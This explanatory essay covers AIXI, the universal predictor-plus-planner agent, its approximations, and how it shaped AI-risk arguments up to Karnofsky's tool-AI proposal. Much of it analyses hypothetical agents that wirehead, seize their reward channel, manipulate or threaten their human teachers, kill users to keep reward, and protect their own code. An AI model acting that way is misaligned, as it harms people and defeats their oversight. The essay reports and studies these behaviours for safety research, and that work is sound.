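# How AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner shaped thinking about AI risk

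## How AIXI joins a universal predictor to a reward-maximising planner

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combining Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Sequential decision theory finds the best series of actions for an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it defines what an agent would do with unlimited computing power, and researchers can compare real systems against that definition.

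In this literature, an agent is any system that interacts with an environment in repeated cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives a percept, and its next action may depend on everything that has happened so far. AIXI has two parts, a predictor and a planner. The predictor assigns probabilities to the next percepts, given the past and, where they matter, the agent's actions. The planner compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and picks the one that scores best. This division has shaped much thinking about AI risk because it suggests that a powerful system's danger lies in its planner and that a predictor alone would be safe. Whether that is true depends on details of the model.

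### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's predictor receives bits one at a time and gives odds for the next one. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Every program whose output begins with the bits received so far is a candidate explanation of the data, and the rest of its output is its forecast. There are infinitely many such programs and their forecasts differ, so the predictor gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

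A program's weight is the chance that coin flips fed to the machine would spell it out, which is 2 to the minus n for an n-bit program. For the weights to behave like probabilities, no valid program may be the beginning of another. Under that condition they sum to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. Bédard (2025) proves this with a picture in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Each program corresponds to the stretch of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with the program's bits. An n-bit program's stretch has width 2 to the minus n, and the stretches never overlap, so their total width cannot exceed 1. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 fill the line exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

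The universal prior of a string x is then the total weight of the programs that print it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and x* stands for any output that starts with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the prior of the data followed by a 1, divided by the prior of the data alone. That one division does all the Bayesian updating. When a new bit arrives, every program that printed the opposite bit drops out, while the survivors keep their weights relative to one another and the division rescales them. Short programs dominate the forecast, as Occam's razor recommends, though no program that fits the data loses its place. (The probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more.)

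What gives the method its standing is a theorem about its total error. Let μ be the true source of the bits, which may be random, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's result as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

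The left side is the squared gap between the forecast probability of a 0 and the true one, averaged over the source's possible outputs and summed over all time. The right side is a finite number, proportional to the complexity of the source apart from a constant that depends on the choice of machine. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347 plus that constant. Ignoring the constant, the forecasts can be off by ten percentage points or more (an expected squared gap of at least 0.01) at most about 34,700 times in an infinite future.

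The proof is short when the sequence is deterministic. Let a be the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. For any a between 0 and 1, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. Summing over the whole sequence turns the right-hand side into −½ times the logarithm of the product of all the a's, and that product is the prior M of the whole sequence. M is at least 2 to the minus K, since the shortest program for the sequence is one of the terms in the sum that defines M. The total error is therefore at most ½ ln 2 times K, or about 0.35 for each bit of complexity. The theorem requires the source to be computable, but nobody needs to know what the source is. It also assumes that the predictor's outputs don't affect the source.

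M, however, is uncomputable. Computing it exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Running more programs for longer approximates M from below. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes today's language models as such approximations. These models are trained by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict parts of its data from other parts. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text before it. This training involves no actions or reward, so its objective falls on the predictor's side of the division. But a similar objective alone does not guarantee that a trained network satisfies Solomonoff's error bound.

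### The AIXI equation

Hutter observed in his first paper that prediction is enough when a system's output does not influence its environment, as in classification or weather forecasting. Playing a game requires more, because what the player sees next depends on the player's own move. Hutter therefore changed the hypotheses so that each program represents an environment, taking the agent's actions as input and returning percepts. The agent and environment are separate machines connected only by shared tapes, so the agent does not appear inside the world it models.

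Each percept consists of an ordinary observation o and a numerical reward r. The agent receives the reward through the same channel as everything else it perceives, and the predictor forecasts it in the same way as the rest. The reward is the only part of the model that specifies the agent's purpose. An agent that could take control of the channel would have reason to do so, a failure called wireheading. Hutter let the environment set the reward because people would eventually be part of that environment and would want to dictate what counts as good.

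Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole model in one line. In slightly condensed form, their equation for the action that AIXI takes at time t is

$$\text{action}_t \;=\; \underset{a_t}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_{t+m}}\;\sum_{e_{t+m}}\;\Big[\,\sum_{i=t}^{t+m} r_i\,\Big]\;\sum_{q\,\in\,Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here e stands for a whole percept, observation and reward together. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the sum on the far right, which is the predictor. For a complete story of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to some future one, Q is the set of programs that return the story's percepts when they receive its actions. The sum adds up the weights of every program q in Q. Programs that conflict with what has already happened contribute nothing, so the updating from Solomonoff induction carries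 over unchanged.

The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect in the future part of the story. Everything to the left of the bracket is the planner. It uses sums to average over percepts, because the environment determines them, and maximums to pick the best actions, because the agent chooses those. The sums and maximums must alternate in order of time, since a later action may depend on earlier percepts. The calculation starts at the last future cycle and works backwards to the present, where the outermost operation returns the action itself. The agent performs that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

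The number m sets the planner's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Hutter's example is chess with a reward only for winning. A planner that looks one move ahead can't distinguish between most moves, so it plays terribly however good its predictor is. How to choose the horizon remained an open question. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) called the horizon the model's only significant arbitrary element.

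### A lever and two programs

In a toy example, an agent can press a lever or wait, and only two programs fit its history. Pressing the lever pays 1 under program A, which is 3 bits long, and 0 under program B, which is 5 bits long. Waiting pays 0.5 under both.

The raw weights are 1/8 for A and 1/32 for B, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. With a horizon of one cycle, the expected reward for pressing the lever is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, against 0.5 for waiting, so the planner presses. If the maximum in the equation is replaced with a minimum and nothing else changes, the planner waits. Both agents have the same forecasts but act in opposite ways.

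Suppose the maximiser presses the lever and gets no reward. That percept rules out program A and leaves program B with all the weight, so the maximiser expects 0 from the lever and waits from then on. The minimiser would now keep pressing the lever if it had seen the same result. But it has been waiting, and because both programs predicted 0.5 for waiting, its weights will stay at 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as it waits.

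A longer horizon changes this. Over N cycles, a minimiser that always waits collects 0.5N. If it presses once to find out, it expects 0.4N + 0.4, because there is a one-in-five chance that it discovers how to collect nothing for the rest of the run. Pressing has the lower expected total once N is greater than 4. The equation contains no separate instruction to explore; the agent gathers information when the planner calculates that doing so is worthwhile. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as implicit for this reason.

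The stubborn minimiser also exposes a gap in the error guarantee. Hutter extended Solomonoff's bound to the case with actions, where the summed squared error over all percepts is at most ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. This guarantees that forecasts converge to the truth only along the history that actually happens. The minimiser perfectly predicts what happens when it waits, but its estimate for the lever can stay wrong for ever without violating the bound. A planner needs those untested forecasts to compare what it will do with what it might have done. So the predictor's quality depends partly on the planner, whose actions determine what data the predictor receives.

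The results about AIXI as a whole are weaker than those about its predictor. In his 2003 overview, Hutter concedes that nothing like the loss bounds for sequence prediction can hold for any active agent. He proves that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also expects AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense, but does not prove it. The often repeated statement that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible depends on accepting a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed later, which is expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AIXI is the upper bound of this measure by definition.

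The predictor and the planner also differ in computability. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the predictor's mixture can be approximated from below, but the AIXI agent cannot. Hutter defined a variant called AIXItl, with limits on time t and program length l, but each of its decisions takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For programs of up to 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

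### A version that runs on a workstation

Veness and his co-authors, including Hutter, replaced each part with something practical to compute. They developed the resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, in papers between 2009 and 2011. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same project, presents the agent as a direct approximation of AIXI's planning and prediction components.

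The predictor is context-tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that forecasts the next bit from the last few. A context tree sorts the past by its most recent bits, and each leaf counts the zeros and ones that followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the leaf gives the next 1 a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros yield 0.875. Since nobody knows beforehand how many bits of context matter, the algorithm averages over all trees up to depth *D*. A tree whose description takes *n* bits gets weight 2^(−*n*), which is Solomonoff's penalty on complexity applied to a much smaller class of hypotheses. Averaging over the trees one by one would take on the order of 2^(2^*D*) steps, but a recursive shortcut takes a number proportional to *D*. The algorithm uses the agent's own actions as context but never forecasts them.

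The planner is Monte Carlo tree search (the MC in the name). Calculating the alternating maxima and sums exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the horizon, so the search samples possible futures instead. It tries an action, draws a percept from the predictor, and repeats this until it reaches the horizon. It then adds up the simulated rewards and records them at every step along the way. Later samples favour actions that have scored well or been tried few times. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

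Unlike the ideal model, the practical version could not rely on planning alone to make it explore. Its horizons of 2 to 12 cycles were too short to include enough of the later benefits of exploration, so the designers forced random actions during learning, at a rate that declined over time.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In the simplest, it looks for the rewarding cell in a corridor of four cells that all look alike. In Tiger, it must choose between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair, so the agent must sit to listen and stand up before it can open a door. There are also two larger mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent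 with a small bias, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. The ninth game is a version of Pacman in which the agent perceives only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight and the smell or sight of food. This game has about 10^60 underlying states and nobody knows the best policy for it, so they used it to test how the method scales.

For the other eight games, the paper reports how much experience and search the agent needed to play near-optimally. It also tests the same predictor with a cruder planner, which tries each first action many times, follows it with random actions, and picks the first action with the best average reward, so it never works out a sequence of moves.

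| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per move | Reward per cycle, tree search | Reward per cycle, crude planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
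| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best possible average in this form of Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent had essentially solved the game. Moves took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds. Across the games, the agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, although Active-LZ has no score for noughts and crosses because the game has too many possible percepts for it to handle.

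The last two columns show how much the choice of planner matters when the predictor stays the same. In most of the games it hardly affects the score. In Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand and open a door in that order, the same predictor earns almost 4 per cycle with one planner and loses about 1 with the other. The authors suspect that their modest set of games understates the importance of planning, because most of them reward an accurate model more than a long plan. The experiment shows that engineers can build the two parts separately and replace one while keeping the other. This was bound to be possible in a system designed that way, so it tells us little about systems without that design.

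### Two claims that need separating

People often make two claims about the division together. The first is that it is a correct analysis of intelligence, so anything that acts intelligently amounts to a predictor plus a planner that uses it. The second, the harmless-predictor view, is that the predictor alone poses no danger, and that danger arises only with the planner and its reward.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the basic argument for AIXI's design. Decision theory specifies how to act in a known environment, and Solomonoff induction supplies the best available approximation to an unknown one, so acting optimally on that approximation should do as well as anything can. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, go further and try to derive the design from requirements on outward behaviour alone. They require that the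 agent's guesses take the form of programs, that its choices among bets be consistent, that it start out indifferent between programs except for their length, and that it not change its mind when an observation agrees with its guess. They prove that an agent meeting the consistency requirement acts as if it holds probabilities and maximises expected reward. Together the four requirements yield Solomonoff induction, and extended versions yield AIXI.

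But a result of this kind concerns how behaviour can be described. An agent may choose as if it consulted a table of probabilities, yet have no separate component that we could use as a forecaster. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also proposes a rival universal agent called AIQI. It is "model-free", meaning that it estimates how good actions are without first modelling what the environment will do. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, its computable version uses context-tree weighting, and the paper compares the two directly. If agents of both kinds can be universal, AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner is one option among several, and the first claim holds at most as a description of what ideal agents achieve.

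Even if the first claim is entirely right, the harmless-predictor view does not follow. Separating the part that forecasts from the part that chooses doesn't settle what happens when somebody uses the forecasts. Solomonoff's theorem assumes a source that stays the same whatever the predictor outputs, and Hutter confined pure prediction to systems whose output does not influence the environment. In that setting, harmlessness is close to an assumption of the model, and the assumption fails once people act on the forecasts. The inside of the predictor is not obviously inert either. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and some theorists argue that a few of them could contain agents with aims of their own (the malign prior).

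A predictor is less harmless than the lever example suggests. Switching from maximising to minimising reward reversed the behaviour without changing the forecasts, so all the danger seems to lie in the planner. But suppose program B is the true one and pressing the lever also breaks something valuable that neither program includes. The maximiser presses because the predictor gave the wrong program a probability of 0.8 and left out the breakage. A person who read the same forecast and wanted the same reward would also have pressed.

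Someone could also deny that intelligence divides into a predictor and a planner, consider AIXI a poor guide to minds and machines, and still believe that a system trained only to predict text is safe to build.

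## 2000–2011: AIXI becomes the standard example of a dangerous agent

Hutter himself described how an agent like AIXI might turn against the people who reward it, in his 2005 book (pp. 238–239) and, in nearly the same words, in his 2003 overview. He begins with a robot that learns from reward in the physical world. A malfunctioning robot earns less, so one that maximises reward will maintain its own hardware even if nobody asks it to. A sufficiently intelligent agent may also increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human "teachers". If there are no people to manipulate, for example because the reward depends on the agent's own survival, AIXI may hack into its reward feedback. Hutter thought it would probably resist doing so because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he argued that most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

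He also wrote that manipulation was not a problem specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. His comparison with drugs is less convincing, because drugs damage the person who takes them, while an agent that fixes its reward at the maximum may keep its other senses and its ability to plan. In the AIXI equation, survival has value only as a way to collect more reward. AIXI would therefore resist tampering only if it reduced the total reward it could expect to collect. By one account, Hutter said after a talk in 2010 that he could prove AIXI would leave its reward alone in some cases, but not in all.

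In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued on a mailing list that AIXI cannot recognise itself. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two identical agents in identical positions will choose alike, so they have good reason to cooperate. According to Yudkowsky, AIXI would betray its own copy because it would not see this symmetry. Its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of them contains an exact copy of AIXI. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, also credits Yudkowsky with an early version of the wireheading argument, which holds that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users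 were trying to train it to do.

In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to accept, after discussions with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky conceded that he might have misremembered, but he recalled Hutter answering the worry with a variant of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply, and so would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next few seconds. Carl Shulman, a colleague who had seemed to confirm the story, had overheard a conversation with a different researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hutter's published view at the time was the one in his book.

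### How the predictor and the planner lead to wireheading

The wireheading argument depends on AIXI receiving its reward as data. Suppose people watch a cleaning robot and press a button when the floor is clean. The button writes a 1 into a memory cell, which the robot reads. Some programs in the predictor's mixture predict a reward whenever the floor is clean and people see it. Others predict whatever number the cell contains. As long as nothing interferes with the cell, both kinds make the same predictions and both remain in the mixture.

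Then the button sticks, or the robot brushes against the wiring, and the cell reads 1 while the floor is dirty. This rules out the programs that predict reward from the state of the floor and leaves those that predict it from the contents of the cell. The predictor is right, because the reward in the AIXI equation is the number received. The planner then chooses writing to the cell, which gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, over cleaning, which gives a reward only when somebody notices and presses the button.

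The danger to people comes from the planner's horizon. Suppose that once the robot controls the cell, there is a 1% risk in each cycle that somebody will disconnect it permanently. Its expected total reward over 1,000 cycles is about 99, compared with 1,000 if nobody could interfere. It therefore has much to gain by stopping people from interfering, and a sufficiently capable robot might do that by killing them. Over ten cycles the figures are about 9.5 and 10, so it has little to gain, which is why steep discounting looked like a remedy.

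The argument assumes that the agent learns what tampering would do. But its predictions about actions it has never tried can stay wrong forever, as in the example of the minimiser with the lever. So an AIXI that never had reason to interfere with the cell might go on cleaning indefinitely.

### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) put the argument into a formal model. The model splits the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

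Ring and Orseau compared four agents that use the same predictor and the same rule for choosing actions. The agents differ only in what they value and at which times that value counts.

| Agent | What it values | When it counts | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Every step up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | The sooner the better, with the value halving at each step | Yes |
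| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Every step up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that was improbable beforehand | One step at a fixed distance in the future | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds that have no box. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward in those other worlds. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

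$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 67% for an agent that earns 0.5 on average by honest work, and about 91% for one that earns 0.9. So an agent that is already doing well needs more evidence before it cheats, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as sure as the argument requires.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence. Suppose it would take ten steps to achieve the goal honestly and four to make the box display a fake sequence of observations that satisfies it. Since value halves at each step, the honest route is worth 2⁻¹⁰, and the fake is worth 2⁻⁴ if the box exists. The agent prefers the fake once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/64, or about 1.6%. A goal written in terms of observations therefore does not protect against wireheading.

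The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its prior, which means ruling out as many environments as it can. It learns nothing from the delusion box's output because it wrote the program the box is running. Every environment with a box would have produced the same observations, so the agent has to look at the inner environment to rule any out. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But nothing in its utility function protects people, and an experiment that harms them could be very informative.

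### Predicting well as a goal

Of the four, the prediction-seeking agent matters most for the harmless-predictor view. It gets one unit of utility for each correct prediction and can predict using Solomonoff induction. Each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight on possible worlds, so the number of errors before the agent identifies an environment is roughly the number of bits in its description. If the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent makes up to about 1,000 errors before learning it. But the possible worlds with a delusion box have more combined weight than the true world alone. If that combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that it has a box. It then programs the box to show something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, so it predicts perfectly from then on but no longer observes the real world.

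The prediction-seeking agent has a planner that compares actions by how many correct predictions would follow. Solomonoff's predictor could make the same forecasts, but it has no planner and so no way to make the next bit easier to predict.

The agent uses its predictor twice, to forecast the results of its actions and to make the guesses that earn utility. In Ring and Orseau's fully informed version, the planner is given the true environment, but the guesses still come from the universal prior. The agent therefore still benefits from simplifying its observations, because that makes them easier to guess. If the guesses also used the true environment, they would always be right in a deterministic world, and the box would be useless.

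This supports the view that a predictor is harmless when it only outputs forecasts and cannot influence its data. It also shows how easily an engineer could turn a predictor into a prediction-seeking agent, by rewarding it for correct predictions and letting it choose actions that affect what it will have to predict.

### What happens when the agent can die

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They introduce a fifth agent that values only survival, scoring 1 whenever its original code is intact. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the reinforcement-learning agent is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zeros. The agent can then guarantee itself a reward of 1 only while its own code is intact. Maximising reward therefore requires the same actions as preserving the code, so the fully informed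 reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.

Hutter compared AIXI to drug users and expected concern for survival to keep it from hacking its reward. In this model, the hacked reward instead gives the agent a reason to survive. The agent can alter its reward without changing its other observations, so it loses nothing by hacking. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which makes it harder for them to notice threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

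Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that their arguments about the box work for any way of assigning probabilities to histories. A planner with a much cruder predictor than Solomonoff's would also use the box once it was sure enough that the box existed. AIXI gave researchers a precise agent to reason about, but the failure comes from maximising something the agent receives as input.

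Some writers on AI risk excluded agents like AIXI from their main concern. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents that seek only to maximize expected reward, because they may wirehead and may be unable to protect or improve their hardware, since they have no model of themselves. It focuses on advanced AI with a utility function over states of the world. So AIXI was the standard example of an agent that takes over its own reward, but it didn't represent every dangerous AI that people had in mind.

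### Dewey's and Hibbard's repairs

Two repairs from this period try to make the agent value something other than its input. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that treats the right utility function as unknown and learns about it from evidence. He argued that a reward-maximiser would alter its surroundings to get reward whether or not it achieved its designers' aims. For instance, it might replace the people who reward it with a more reliable mechanism. His value learner instead chooses

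$$\text{action}_t=\underset{a_t}{\arg\max}\;\sum_h P(h\mid \text{past},a_t)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a complete history up to the horizon and U is a candidate utility function. The first probability is a forecast of what will happen. The second is the probability that U is the right utility function, given h. A reward of 1 now matters only as evidence about U, and a 1 that the agent wrote itself should provide no such evidence.

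Whether the agent gains by pressuring people depends on the rule for P(U | h), which the designers have to supply. Suppose people are equally likely to want an easy task, worth 1, or a hard one, worth 0.2, and the agent can ask them which they want before doing one of the two. Doing the wrong task is worth nothing. Asking honestly gives an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent pressures people into choosing the easy task and the rule treats their answer as true, the expected value is 1. If the rule treats an answer given under pressure as no evidence, pressuring them gives only 0.5, so the agent asks honestly. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) worked out the conditions under which some agents have an incentive to influence the values they acquire, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

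Hibbard's repair has two steps. The agent learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of the model. If q₀ is the learned model and z is a possible history of its internal states, the utility of a history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

In one of his examples, the agent directly observes a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch, but the score depends on the switch in its model, not on what it sees. If it kept overwriting its view, it would lose track of the switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves its view alone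 to get the information it needs.

Hibbard acknowledges that this incentive disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without further observation. He demonstrates the method with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. They might specify "John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to find something in the model that matches the description. The agent may find no match, or the wrong one. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. Yudkowsky posed a general form of this difficulty as an open problem. He asked for an AIXI-like agent that would maximise something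 in an external world, such as the number of gliders (moving patterns) in the simulated Game of Life, without its designers fixing in advance how it should represent that world.

Ring and Orseau's repair, the knowledge-seeking agent, changes the objective and keeps the predictor used by the three agents that fail. Dewey's value learner also keeps the forecasts of percepts but adds a second set of probabilities, about values. No percept directly reveals the right utility function, so Solomonoff's error bound does not guarantee that these probabilities are accurate.

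Hibbard changes the predictor by replacing the mixture of programs with the single most probable model, and he defines the utility function over that model's internal states. Solomonoff induction treats two programs of equal length as interchangeable if they always print the same output, but the choice between them can matter in Hibbard's scheme, because only one might contain a variable for John Smith's health. As Hibbard says, switching to a single model does not stop wireheading by itself. The new objective keeps the agent from tampering with its observations, but it needs a predictor that represents the things the utility function refers to, in addition to forecasting accurately.

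Manipulating teachers, the problem Hutter raised, corrupts the source of reward rather than the signal between that source and the agent, which is what the delusion box corrupts. Hibbard's first repair does not prevent such manipulation, since an agent that values people's satisfaction, and models it accurately, could still change people so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a separate problem. He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so the agent gains nothing by changing their values later. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits Hutter with raising the possibility of this manipulation.

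### Reward as a signal

Hutter's published position later became more pessimistic. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2020, refers to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and cites Ring and Orseau for it. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to advanced agents in general in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their example, a box displays a number showing how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is correct by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

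They assume that the agent thinks of hypotheses at least as well as a person does, decides rationally what to learn, has no strong initial bias towards the first hypothesis, and loses little by running the test. Such an agent would probably run the test and discover that only the camera matters. This fills the gap left by AIXI's possible failure to explore, but it depends on the assumption that the agent loses little by testing. They also assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to intervene in its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest over resources. Because the agent could always use more resources to make its reward a little more secure, they conclude that the result would probably be catastrophic.

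One objection is that this misrepresents what reward is for. Designers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, and don't value the number itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning (2016)* expresses the difference in symbols. A principal, the person the agent works for, assigns an inner reward u(s) to the state of the world s. The agent observes only r = d(u(s)), where d stands for whatever happens to the signal on the way. The principal wants a high u(s), but AIXI maximises r, which can be 1 whatever u(s) is if the agent has rewired its sensor.

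A commenter on the founding announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies AI risk through variants of AIXI, applies this objection to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. According to the commenter, they show that no schedule of rewards can teach a certain class of learners the desired behaviour, which is unsurprising because the mathematical problem those learners solve does not require reward to be a useful signal. In practice, developers first train a model to predict a shared body of data, then use reward over short episodes, through a relatively secure channel. People can judge short episodes fairly easily, and the earlier training may make the model's behaviour elsewhere easier to predict. The commenter thinks an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are, is the better model.

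The wireheading argument still holds for AIXI despite this objection, because AIXI by definition maximises the reward it receives, whatever its designers meant that reward to represent. The objection does challenge extending the argument to systems that people train with reward, since, as Alex Turner later argued, a trained system need not pursue reward at all. AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning over long horizons approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but concedes that it has not yet made this claim rigorous.

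## 2011–2016: The proposal to keep the predictor and remove the agent

Dewey and Hibbard tried to make agents like AIXI safer by changing what the planner values. Holden Karnofsky asked why anyone needed to build an agent at all. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether donors should support the Singularity Institute. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2011 he discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued its work. Karnofsky's proposal appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited transcript of the call followed by six weeks of emails.

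During the call, Karnofsky suggested that a computer that could predict the state of the world after each possible action could report its predictions to people instead of acting on them. Tallinn replied that working out the answer might itself be dangerous, since a powerful system could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what actually happened.

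### Karnofsky's two programs

Three days later Karnofsky emailed Tallinn a two-line program. One line uses a set of data to predict the consequences of a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. The program is only a predictor, so a person has to think of the action and decide whether the predicted result is good.

On 18 May he sent a longer program for what he called the Google Maps AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), because he pictured it working like the route planner. In symbols, it finds

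$$\text{suggestion}\;=\;\underset{a\,\in\,A}{\arg\max}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big)$$

and shows the result to the user. Here A is a fixed list of possible actions, D is a fixed set of data, f is the predictor, and U is a score that the program builds from the user's request.

| Step in the program | What it does | Part of the division |
|---|---|---|
| `construct_utility_function` | Turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes | Planner |
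| `foreach` | Goes through every action on the list | Planner |
| `prediction_function` | Forecasts the outcome of an action from the data | Predictor |
| `utility_function` | Scores the forecast outcome | Planner |
| `if` | Keeps the action if it beats the best one so far | Planner |
| `report` | Displays the winning action and its predicted consequences | Takes the place of execution |

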